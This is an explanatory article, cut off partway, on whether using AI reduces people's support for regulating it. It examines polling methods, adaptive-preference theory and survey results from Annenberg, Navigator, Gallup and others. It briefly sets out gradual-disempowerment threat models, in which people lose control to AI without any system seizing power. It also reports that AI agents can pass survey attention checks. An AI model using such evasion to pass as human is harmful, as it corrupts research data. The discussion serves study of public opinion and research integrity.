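# Does using AI lower people's support for regulating it? The polling evidence

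## What is the claim, and what would a poll have to show?

The use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as chatbots has grown fast since they reached the general public at the end of 2022. Over the same years, legislators in many countries have argued about how to regulate AI, including whether companies must test a system before releasing it, who pays when it does harm, and which decisions a bank or an employer may leave to it. Pollsters ask people how often they use AI and whether the government should do more to control it.

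One long-term worry is that people who use AI will benefit from it or come to depend on it, for work, advice or perhaps company, and so will want less regulation than they otherwise would. Politicians would then hear fewer complaints and feel less pressure to correct harms that build up slowly.

Any step in this chain could fail. An office worker may use a chatbot daily because her employer insists on it, and resent it. Dependence doesn't obviously turn people against rules either, since nearly everybody depends on tap water, medicines and aircraft, and few people want safety inspections to end. Politicians also listen to donors and companies, so a shift in public opinion might change policy very little. But the main difficulty is testing the words "than they would have wanted otherwise", because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without AI.

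### Slow harms and who would correct them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seizes power. They think economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. If that work is no longer needed, votes will have less influence too. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. The usual means of correcting course may then fail. Kulveit and colleagues also expect individuals to find more and more personal benefit in AI, and companies to lobby against rules that cut into their profits. They do not say that users will want less regulation. In their scenario, voters may want a great deal of regulation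 but no longer have the influence to get it.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes an earlier version of the slow failure. Institutions use AI to get better at whatever they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the measures drift away from what people cared about. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano expects the public to sense vaguely that things are off and to push for badly aimed reforms, though contented users would also fit this story well. Kasirzadeh's scenario, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses alongside that of Kulveit and colleagues, also involves comparatively mild harms that accumulate. The idea that reliance on AI makes people want less regulation is therefore an addition to the accounts of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues.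 It is also the part of the causal chain that a survey might be able to test.

### The fox, the widows and the chatbot user

Philosophers call a wish that has shrunk to fit a person's circumstances an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster (1983) used the term in *Sour Grapes*, whose title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was examining a problem in utilitarianism, the view that a good social arrangement gives people as much as possible of what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them, so Elster argues that his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

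The philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable is slightly off as an illustration, because the fox wrongly believes the grapes are unripe. In the purer case, he makes no mistake about the grapes and simply stops wanting them. Elster's point is that the change happens without the fox's awareness, whereas a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less plans the change and can give reasons for it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding on to a desire that one cannot satisfy.

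The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Cambridge lectures, that people whom society treats badly often lack the courage to desire what luckier people desire with ease, and adjust their wishes to what is feasible. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum retells one of Sen's examples, a survey from 1944. A year after the great famine in Bengal, a public health institute asked people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6% called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in both health and nutrition. Anyone who took those answers at face value would have concluded that the widowers needed medical care more.

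Unlike the fox and the widows, who want less of something they lack, the chatbot user has something, likes it, and stops wanting rules that might take it away or make it slower or more expensive. A closer parallel is the endowment effect, which Nussbaum describes in her summary of work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People value an item more when they already own it and might lose it than when they have the chance to buy it. Dissonance could also play a part. Somebody who relies on a chatbot all day while believing that its maker is reckless holds two conflicting thoughts, and dropping the wish for regulation is one way to ease the discomfort. So an adaptive preference, in the case of AI, is one that has shifted to fit what a person has or depends on, without the person having found good reasons for the change, which stretches Elster's term slightly.

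### Learning is different

People also change their minds because they learn something. A woman might want strict licensing of medical chatbots because she expects them to give dangerous advice. She then uses one for a year, compares its answers with her doctor's, finds them sound, and decides that the drawbacks of licensing outweigh its benefits. She may be wrong, since one patient is unlikely to see rare errors, but she has weighed evidence. Her neighbour uses the same chatbot for a year and learns nothing about its accuracy, but realises he would hate to be without it. Both now tell a pollster that they want less regulation, and the pollster records the same answer for each.

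Learning can just as well increase support for regulation. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a court case may want more rules than before. Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had adapted to these conditions and apparently felt no anger about them until a government programme taught them about health and their situation. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor.

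According to Nussbaum, Elster suggested that an observer could tell the two apart by whether the change reverses. Changes that come from learning tend to be irreversible, while adaptive preferences shift back and forth with circumstances, as when someone prefers the city when in the city and the country when in the country. Applying this test to AI would mean taking the tool away for some months. If the person's wish for regulation came back, it had probably given way to convenience; otherwise, the person had probably learned something. The test is rough because people forget what they learned, and habits can outlast whatever formed them.

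Elster also distinguished adaptation from manipulation, in which someone else deliberately influences a person's desires, and from wishful thinking, which distorts a person's view of the facts but leaves the desire unchanged. If an industry advertising campaign persuaded users to stop wanting regulation, their use of AI was not the cause. A user who has come to think AI is harmless has changed a belief about AI, perhaps because of good evidence or perhaps because the belief is pleasant. A poll with a single question about regulation cannot distinguish these cases.

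Nussbaum thinks Elster was too hard on adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are no worse off, and she herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. In her view, giving up a wish is regrettable when the wish was for something people have a right to, and deciding what they have a right to takes a theory of justice. So even perfect proof that AI users had adapted would not settle whether anyone should be concerned. If the regulation they stopped wanting was useless, they have lost nothing. Surveys can help answer the factual question of whether using AI changed people's views, and by how much.

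### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A finding that AI users are less keen on regulation than non-users describes a difference between two groups. It does not by itself show that using AI changes people's minds, which is a claim about its effect on individuals, or that support for regulation will fall as more people take up AI, which is a claim about change over time.

The newspaper has reported a use gap, which is the difference in support for regulation, at one point in time, between people who use AI more and people who use it less or not at all. A pollster can measure this gap with a cross-sectional poll, which questions each person once. The results go into a crosstab, a table that splits the answers to one question by group, with daily users in one column, for example, and people who never use AI in the next.

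Another measure is the change in overall support as AI use spreads, regardless of who uses it. Pollsters track this by asking fresh samples the same question, in the same words, year after year. The last is the change in a person's own view after they start using AI, which is what the worry is about. Measuring this takes a panel survey, which goes back to the same people, or an experiment, in which researchers choose at random who uses AI and then compare the groups. The average difference between the groups is called the treatment effect.

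An invented town of 100 adults shows how much these quantities can differ. At the start, 20 people use AI, and half of them want more regulation, compared with 70% of the other 80. Some years later, 60 people use it. Before the 40 new users started, 70% of them wanted more regulation, the same as other non-users. The table compares what happens if they keep their views with what happens if their support gradually falls to 50%, the same as the original users'.

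| | Users wanting more regulation | Non-users wanting more regulation | Use gap | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 20 users | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 66% |
| Later: 60 users, nobody changes their mind | 63% | 70% | 7 points | 66% |
| Later: 60 users, newcomers drift | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 58% |

The use gap is a misleading measure of opinion change here. It shrinks by about two thirds in the version where nobody changed their mind and stays the same in the version where eight people did. The original gap could have arisen just because people who dislike regulation took up AI first.

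Overall support is a better measure in this example, because it falls only if the newcomers' views drift. If newcomers come to resemble existing users and nothing else changes, overall support should fall by the rise in use multiplied by the gap in support between users and non-users, which here is 40% of 20 points, or 8 points. Other events can hide that fall. If a scandal turned eight other townspeople in favour of regulation, the total would return to 66%. A panel survey would still detect the drift, because it would show support falling among newcomers and rising among other people. But people choose when to start using AI, and whatever prompted them to start, such as a new job, may also have changed their politics. An experiment removes that problem, but it usually gives people only a short and somewhat artificial experience of AI.

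### Samples and margins

All of these comparisons rest on samples, and a sample can mislead by chance or because it was badly constructed. The margin of error accounts for chance by giving a range around a poll's figure. If the pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true figure. For a share near one half, the margin in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of people questioned, so a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points.

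Crosstabs have much larger margins of error than the headline figure. If 250 of those 1,000 people use AI daily, the margin for daily users is about 6 points. The margin for the difference between them and the other 750 is about 7 points, because both figures can be off. A use gap of 5 points in such a poll could easily be due to chance. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the population, usually widens the margins further.

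How pollsters choose their sample is a separate problem. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, though many of those people never answer. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for small payments, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards by traits such as age, sex and education. Opt-in polls are cheap and quick, and they work well enough for many questions. They call for particular caution on AI because people who fill in online surveys for money are probably more at ease with software than others of the same age and education, and weighting by those traits cannot correct for that. The formula for the margin of error also doesn't strictly apply to volunteers, though many pollsters print one anyway.

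The word "panel" has two meanings in polling. Survey companies use it for the standing pool of people from which they draw respondents, so a poll of "panel members" may question each person only once about AI. It is a panel survey in the sense used here only if the company asks the same people the same questions again and links each person's answers. Some of those people will have dropped out in between, and if heavy AI users drop out more often than others, the change among those who remain will be a biased estimate of the change in everyone.

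## How do polls measure AI use and support for regulation?

Polls measure AI use by asking people about it, and the answers depend heavily on the question. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese, Gallup, 2025) reports a survey of 3,975 American adults from a probability-based panel, conducted between 26 November and 4 December 2024 in partnership with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. The survey also asked about six common kinds of product that contain AI: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. In the past week, 99% of adults had used at least one of these, and 83% had used at least four. Half of those who said they had not used AI had used five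 or six.

The 99% figure includes everyone who came into contact with AI, whether or not they noticed, while the 36% figure includes only people who believe that something they used contains AI. Answers to the second question therefore depend partly on knowing which products contain AI. College graduates were more likely than other adults to say yes (47% against 31%), but some of that difference may come from how well they recognise AI rather than how much they use it.

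How a survey measures AI use can also affect whether users appear more worried about misinformation. Maese reports no meaningful difference between self-described users and non-users in how they expect AI to affect the spread of false information. But in the same survey, 75% of people who used five or six of the listed products expected a negative effect, compared with 64% of those who used the fewest.

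### Chatbots, named tools and frequency

People who check a weather app hardly depend on AI in a way that might change their politics. Questions about chatbot use are more relevant. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. It also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads those summaries without using a chatbot.

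Naming examples of AI in a question helps only if respondents pay attention to them. The Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) asked voters how often they used applications such as Alexa, Siri, Google, Bing and ChatGPT, and 31% answered "never". That is hard to believe, since 87% of adults in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) had used a search engine in the past month. Many of Cicero's respondents presumably answered based on their own idea of AI rather than the listed examples. *How Americans View AI Tools* (Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) found that only six in ten Americans count chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational robots as AI.

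Frequency questions have a similar weakness because people interpret words like "sometimes" and "very often" differently. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 16% of Americans used AI tools "very often" and 25% "sometimes". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the past month and classed people as heavy users if they answered "many times" or "almost every day". A survey for the non-profit Fathom, described in Axios's *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, put weekly use at nearly two thirds.

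| What the survey counted | When | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI-enabled product in the past week (Maese) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 36% |
| Used at least one of six products containing AI in the past week (Maese) | Nov–Dec 2024 | 99% |
| Asked a chatbot a question in the past month (Verasight) | Sept 2025 | 59% |
| Use AI weekly or more (Axios) | Jan–Feb 2026 | nearly two thirds |
| Use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center) | Feb 2026 | 49% |
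| Use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center) | Feb 2026 | 24% |
| Used AI almost every day in the past month (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Feb–March 2026 | 22% |

In polls taken within weeks of each other, Fathom found more weekly users of AI than Pew found users of chatbots. The difference may be due to the broader term "AI", the different samples, or both.

### What misreporting does to the use gap

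People's answers vary even when the question stays the same. Annenberg asked 1,237 people its use question twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people's reported use stayed exactly the same relative to one another. The share answering "never" rose from 16% to 21%. Some people had changed their habits, but part of the variation is probably due to people guessing what counts as AI.

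When people misreport whether they use AI, polls can understate the gap in support for regulation between users and non-users. Suppose a town has 50 users, half of whom want more regulation, and 50 non-users, 70% of whom do. The true gap is 20 points. If ten people in each group misreport their use, regardless of their views, support becomes 54% among reported users and 66% among reported non-users, a gap of 12 points.

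Errors in reported AI use can create a false gap in support if they are related to people's views on regulation. Suppose a poll includes 50 users and 50 non-users, and 60% of each group want more regulation. If ten of the users who want it are embarrassed about using AI and deny it, support comes out at 50% among reported users and 67% among reported non-users, a gap of 17 points.

### Five ways to ask about rules

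Some pollsters ask people to judge what the government has done so far to regulate AI. Annenberg asks whether it has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount", and about two thirds of adults choose "too little". Quinnipiac University (2026) asks, yes or no, whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Answers to both questions depend on what the government has done as well as on what people want. If Congress passed a strict law, fewer people might say "too little" even if people wanted as much regulation as before.

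Pew's version is about future regulation. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far or that it would "not go far enough in regulating AI". This measures concern, and people who worry about lax rules may also doubt that officials could write good ones. In the same survey, 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

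*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a survey Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on technology and national competitiveness. Gallup asked respondents to choose between maintaining safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. A large majority chose to keep the rules, though Gallup did not ask which ones.

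Other polls ask people to choose between strict and minimal regulation. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll *AI Toplines* (2026) offered a choice between "Light-touch oversight", under which companies mostly test their own models, and "Safety review", a formal government process before release. It also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with specific rules, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems."

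### Agreement, trade-offs and ceilings

Agree-or-disagree questions suffer from acquiescence bias, which means people tend to give the positive answer when they have no opinion or find the question confusing, as Pew explains in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). AIPI's three agree-or-disagree statements drew between 82% and 86% agreement, while its questions that set out arguments on both sides drew between 55% and 71% support. The proposals also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the format. One of the statements also combines two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, so someone who accepts only one of them cannot answer accurately.

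This bias can distort a use gap if non-users are less sure of their views. They appear to be in Annenberg's spring survey, where 42% of non-users were unsure whether federal or state government should lead on regulating AI, compared with 28% of heavy users. Unsure non-users who agree out of politeness would make the gap look wider. If they instead choose a "not sure" option, measured support among non-users falls and the gap looks narrower, although they have not turned against regulation. The share of unsure answers was 1% on Annenberg's main regulation question, 16% on Pew's, and over a third in a 50-state survey from the Shorenstein Center.

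Asking people to choose between two options makes them less likely to agree out of politeness, but the result then depends on the alternative offered. When AIPI asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose it, so the 63% cannot be read as the share of Americans who want a ban. Mentioning a drawback can also change the result. In the Fathom survey, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to cede control.

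Some questions get so much agreement that AI users and non-users can barely differ, which survey researchers call a ceiling effect. Vigers and Lall report that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. If half the population uses AI, support among users must be at least 94%, even if every non-user agrees, so the gap can be at most 6 points. A user who had become much less enthusiastic about regulation could still agree that there should be some rules.

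Annenberg's question leaves far more room for answers to shift, because a substantial minority chooses the middle answer or "too much". A scale of how much more regulation people want does the same. In YouGov's *AI Uses poll results*, 38% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 35% "somewhat more". A shift from the stronger answer to the milder one would be visible unless the pollster reported only the combined 73%.

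The best test would be to ask people whether they would support regulation that had a drawback for them as users, such as a slower or more expensive chatbot. Gallup's question comes closest, but the drawback it describes is slower AI development, which someone content with her current chatbot may not see as a loss.

### Polls by advocacy groups

AIPI launched in August 2023 to study public opinion and advocate for AI policies (Benton Institute, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 2023). It describes itself as an independent research organisation, though its founder and director, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate advocacy and lobbying non-profit. AIPI's home page shows poll results, such as the 82% who prefer slowing AI development, beside its own argument for governance.

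This affects which questions AIPI asks, though it doesn't make the figures false. Pew and Annenberg ask broadly about the government's role, while AIPI mostly tests particular proposals and describes the dangers they address. If respondents saw its June questions in the published order, they had read repeatedly about bioweapons and cyberattacks before choosing between safety measures and no regulation. To its credit, AIPI gave both supporters' and critics' arguments for eight proposals. But its description of "no regulation" warned that "All responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users". This gives heavy AI users a personal reason to reject that option, whatever they think of rules for companies. Only 8% of the sample chose it.

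The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the June answers by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. Although the June poll covers regulation in detail, none of its 35 questions covers respondents' own use of AI, so it cannot be used to compare support for regulation between users and non-users. An earlier survey of 1,053 people by the institute reports its results by party. The institute has polled regularly since 2023 and may have asked about AI use at some other time.

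### Careless, false and AI-written answers

AIPI found its 1,007 likely voters through web panels, which usually means an opt-in sample. Some panel members, whom Pew Research Center calls bogus respondents, rush through as many paid surveys as they can without answering truthfully. In 2020 Pew estimated that they made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples, depending on the source, and found that they tend to give positive answers. Many also claim to be young, perhaps because researchers especially want young people. When Pew asked an opt-in sample in 2022 whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes, although the true share rounds to zero.

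A few bogus respondents can badly distort a crosstab. Imagine a poll of 1,000 people that includes 60 bogus respondents and 200 genuine daily users of AI. If all 60 claim to use AI daily, they make up 23% of the daily users in the table. If half the genuine daily users support a rule and all 60 bogus ones say yes to it, reported support among daily users rises from 50% to 62%. That would hide a real 10-point gap in support between daily users and other respondents. Respondents who click at random would instead pull the figures towards an even split.

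Random clicking may have affected AIPI's youngest group. Only 44% of its 215 respondents aged 18 to 34 supported a formal safety review, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg's probability sample showed no such shortfall among adults under 30. But random clicking probably doesn't fully explain AIPI's result. When the same young respondents chose between safety measures and no regulation, 75% picked safety measures and 8% picked no regulation, and random answers would have been split more evenly.

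AIPI weights respondents by whether they passed attention checks. But Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) warns that many such checks miss bogus respondents and confuse honest ones. Of three newer remedies Pew tried, trap questions about unlikely behaviour nearly eliminated the habit of saying yes to everything, while matching respondents to a commercial voter file made it worse.

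Software can now fill in surveys too. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could answer like a human and get past the usual checks. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The survey company Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more cause for concern. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, verified humans failed that study's detection tests about 2% of the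 time, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on its rival CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Academics use these platforms to recruit participants, so the rates may not apply to national polls.

Real people also ask chatbots to help them answer. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models at close to a third in text-heavy online jobs, and warns that the model can shape the answer as well as its wording. People have less reason to ask for help with ticking a box than with writing a paragraph. But anyone who uses a chatbot to answer a poll is an AI user, so if they report their use honestly, the chatbot's answers about regulation are counted as the views of AI users.

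## Do people who use AI more want less regulation?

Heavy users of AI are somewhat less likely than other people to say they want more regulation, but most of them still say so. The best figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which used probability samples and published the answers to its regulation question by AI use. It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users had used it more often. In the spring, 16% of adults were non-users, 45% light users and 38% heavy users.

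| How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little | About the right amount | Too much | "Too little" minus "too much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users, spring | 67% | 18% | 14% | 53 points |
| Light users, spring | 70% | 21% | 8% | 62 points |
| Heavy users, spring | 60% | 34% | 5% | 55 points |
| Non-users, summer | 71% | 15% | 13% | 58 points |
| Light users, summer | 70% | 21% | 8% | 62 points |
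| Heavy users, summer | 63% | 29% | 6% | 57 points |

In the spring, heavy users were seven percentage points less likely than non-users to say "too little" and nine points less likely to say "too much". They were 16 points more likely to give the middle answer. The lower share saying "too much" is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use went with opposition to regulation. Subtracting "too much" from "too little" gives 53 points for non-users and 55 for heavy users in the spring, then 58 and 57 in the summer, so the two groups hardly differ on this measure.

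Subtraction may be the wrong measure for the worry about dependence, though. Someone who relies on a chatbot could stop wanting new rules without believing that the government has gone too far. If she is content with things as they are, she would probably choose "about the right amount". Politicians who respond to complaints would hear fewer from a group in which 60% say "too little" than from one in which 70% do, whatever happened to the small minority who think the government has gone too far. The share choosing "about the right amount" is therefore more relevant to this worry, and it rises with use.

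### How certain are the gaps?

These groups are much smaller than the full samples. Annenberg's spring poll had 195 non-users, 585 light users and 546 heavy users. Weighting adds more uncertainty, which pollsters summarise with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of an estimate. Annenberg's was 1.68 in the spring and 1.67 in the summer. The spring poll's 1,330 interviews were therefore about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample.

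The margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

where D is the design effect, p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. For light and heavy users in the spring, this is 1.96 × √(1.68 × [0.70 × 0.30/585 + 0.60 × 0.40/546]), or about 7 points. The gap of 10 points could therefore plausibly be anything from 3 to 17 points, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced it. The calculation assumes that the design effect for the whole sample also holds within each group, which is only approximately true.

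| Heavy users compared with | Gap in "too little", spring | Gap in "too little", summer |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 10 points, ± 7 | 7 points, ± 7 |
| Non-users | 7 points, ± 10 | 8 points, ± 9 |
| Everyone else | 9 points, ± 7 | 7 points, ± 7 |

In the summer survey, the gap between heavy and light users just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the gap between heavy users and everyone else just passes it. Neither survey shows a clear difference between heavy users and non-users in the share answering "too little", mainly because there were so few non-users. The summer survey is also weaker confirmation than a new sample would be, since most of its respondents had taken part in the spring one.

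Heavy users were more likely than non-users to choose the middle answer, "about the right amount", by 16 points in the spring (margin of error about 9) and 14 points in the summer (about 8). The two groups nearly tied on "too little" minus "too much", but the margin of error for that comparison was about 15 points in the spring and 13 in the summer, so the surveys don't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

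### Who thinks the government has done too much?

Non-users are the group most likely to say the government has done "too much" to regulate AI, which is odd because they are also the most pessimistic about it. In the summer, 54% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. The same odd pattern appears in a separate table from the spring survey, in which the Annenberg Public Policy Center split the regulation answers by people's expectations of AI.

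| Expected effect of AI on the United States, spring | Too little | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The people who expect the worst from AI are the most likely to say "too little" and also the most likely to say "too much". Some of them may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI. Others may have taken "done too much" to mean being too involved with AI in general, for example by promoting it. Only about 30 non-users in each survey answered "too much", so a few misunderstandings would affect the result. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the near-tie between non-users and heavy users.

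In the table, support for regulation also follows people's expectations of AI much more closely than their use of it. "Too little" is 40 points more common among people who expect a very negative effect than among those who expect a very positive one, while the largest gap between use groups is 10 points. Heavy users are more optimistic than light users, which could account for part of the gap between use groups. If light and heavy users with the same expectations gave the same answers about regulation, their different mix of expectations would still produce a gap of about 5 points, half of what Annenberg found. This estimate leaves out people who were unsure about AI's effect, and it doesn't show whether using AI made people optimistic or optimistic people took up AI.

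### Other polls that compare users and non-users

Navigator Research, a polling project with an advisory committee of progressive strategists and campaigners, has asked about regulation more directly. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI "to limit its potential negative impact on society". Users and non-users both preferred more regulation, as did most people with a favourable view of AI. The core sample was 1,000 voters from an opt-in panel, with extra interviews among some groups. The wording mentions a harm that regulation might prevent but no drawbacks of regulation, which probably raises support among everyone.

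Navigator Research asked about regulation again in a survey on 1 to 5 October 2026. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love AI. Only 12% of Americans wanted less.

Comparing frequent users with the overall figure understates the use gap, because the overall figure includes frequent users. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which covers the same survey, 56% of Americans use AI at least weekly. If those are the frequent users, support among the other 44% must be about 71% to produce the overall 66%. The use gap is then about 9 points, or between 7 and 11 allowing for rounding. That definition of frequent users looks safe, because the same 56/44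 split almost exactly reproduces Navigator's overall figures for hope and anxiety about AI.

Navigator's gap of about 9 points is close to the one Annenberg found between heavy users and everyone else, although Navigator asked a different question and defined frequent use more broadly. If the October sample was about as large as December's, the gap's margin of error would be at least 6 points, so the agreement between the two pollsters is encouraging but not very precise.

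In the first Hudson Pacific–Logit Group poll, more than three quarters of both AI users and non-users thought stronger regulation was necessary for safety, even if it limited innovation or brought political interference, according to Logit Group. Among all Americans, 78% favoured more regulation even if it slowed AI development. The two groups were about equal in size, since 48% of respondents rarely or never used AI tools. If support was above 75% in both groups and averaged 78%, the groups could differ by only about 6 points in either direction. That assumes the 78% and the figures by use come from the same question or very similar ones. Logit Group's summary gives no dates or sample size, so this result is weaker evidence than Annenberg's or Navigator's.

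It is still useful because the question mentioned a downside of regulation, slower development. But as with Gallup's question, that may matter little to users who are happy with their current chatbot.

The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Support extended to people with the most positive views of AI. Such a right would barely restrict chatbot users, since they could still use chatbots for everything else. People may be happy to use AI for their own tasks but object when an office imposes it on them.

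### Users like AI more, and still want rules

In all of these polls, people who use AI more view it much more favorably, and this gap is several times larger than the gap in support for regulation. In Navigator's October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used it infrequently or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. The Hudson Pacific–Logit poll found that 77% of frequent users thought AI promised real improvements in quality of life, while 71% of infrequent users thought it posed a significant risk to society. A later poll by the same partners found a similar divide. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 80% of skilled daily users had a positive view of AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it a few times.

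| Survey | Difference in attitude between users and others | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026, heavy users and non-users | 25 points (expect AI's effect to be negative) | 8 points (government has done "too little") |
| Navigator Research, October 2026, frequent users and others | 32 points (more anxious than hopeful) | about 9 points (want more regulation) |

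Responses to Annenberg's questions about particular areas of life suggest why the two differences are so unequal. Heavy users are far more likely than non-users to expect benefits from AI. In the spring, 72% of them expected it to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users, and in the summer, 44% expected it to improve education and skills, compared with 14%. But heavy users are about as worried as non-users about some of the harms that regulation might address. 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, and 57% and 58% expected one on jobs. Heavy users were less pessimistic than non-users about children's safety online, but 55% still expected AI to make it worse.

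So a heavy user can believe both that AI will help cure diseases and that companies will misuse her data. Her support for regulation depends mostly on the second belief, which seems to vary little, if at all, with daily AI use. Daily users had a similar mix of feelings in a survey led by Rutgers University, which questioned an opt-in sample of 5,154 people in July 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. These figures may differ from Navigator's because the surveys asked different questions. Navigator asked whether hope or anxiety was stronger, while people who told Rutgers they were worried could still have been more hopeful than worried.

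Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project lets us estimate how much trust in AI matters. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. This trust was 30% among the 80% of adults who wanted to maintain safety and data security rules, and 56% among the 9% who preferred developing AI as fast as possible.

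By these figures, 31 of every 100 adults trust AI, and 24 of those 31 (77%) want to keep the rules. Of the 69 who don't trust it or aren't sure, 56 (81%) want the rules. Support is therefore about 4 points lower among people who trust AI. If users differed from other people only in how much they trust AI, about 79% of them would support the rules, compared with 80% of all adults, a difference too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

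Trust matters more to whether people want fast development with fewer rules. About 16% of people who trust AI prefer this approach, compared with about 6% of everyone else, so most people who trust AI still don't prefer it.

People who build or study AI for a living are extremely familiar with it. Pew Research Center (2025) asked AI experts and the public the same questions, and the experts were far more optimistic about AI. Yet more than half of each group worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because experts may want rules for reasons that casual users don't have, such as knowing how the systems fail. But it does show that people can be very familiar with AI and enthusiastic about it, and still want more regulation.

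### The heaviest users

One poll appears to show the opposite. The Washington AI Network, a forum for government, industry and academia, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 1,501 adults in late May 2026. The survey compared the 18% who used AI "several times a day" with all respondents. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that these heavy users differed from all adults by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. For instance, two thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, compared with 34% of all adults.

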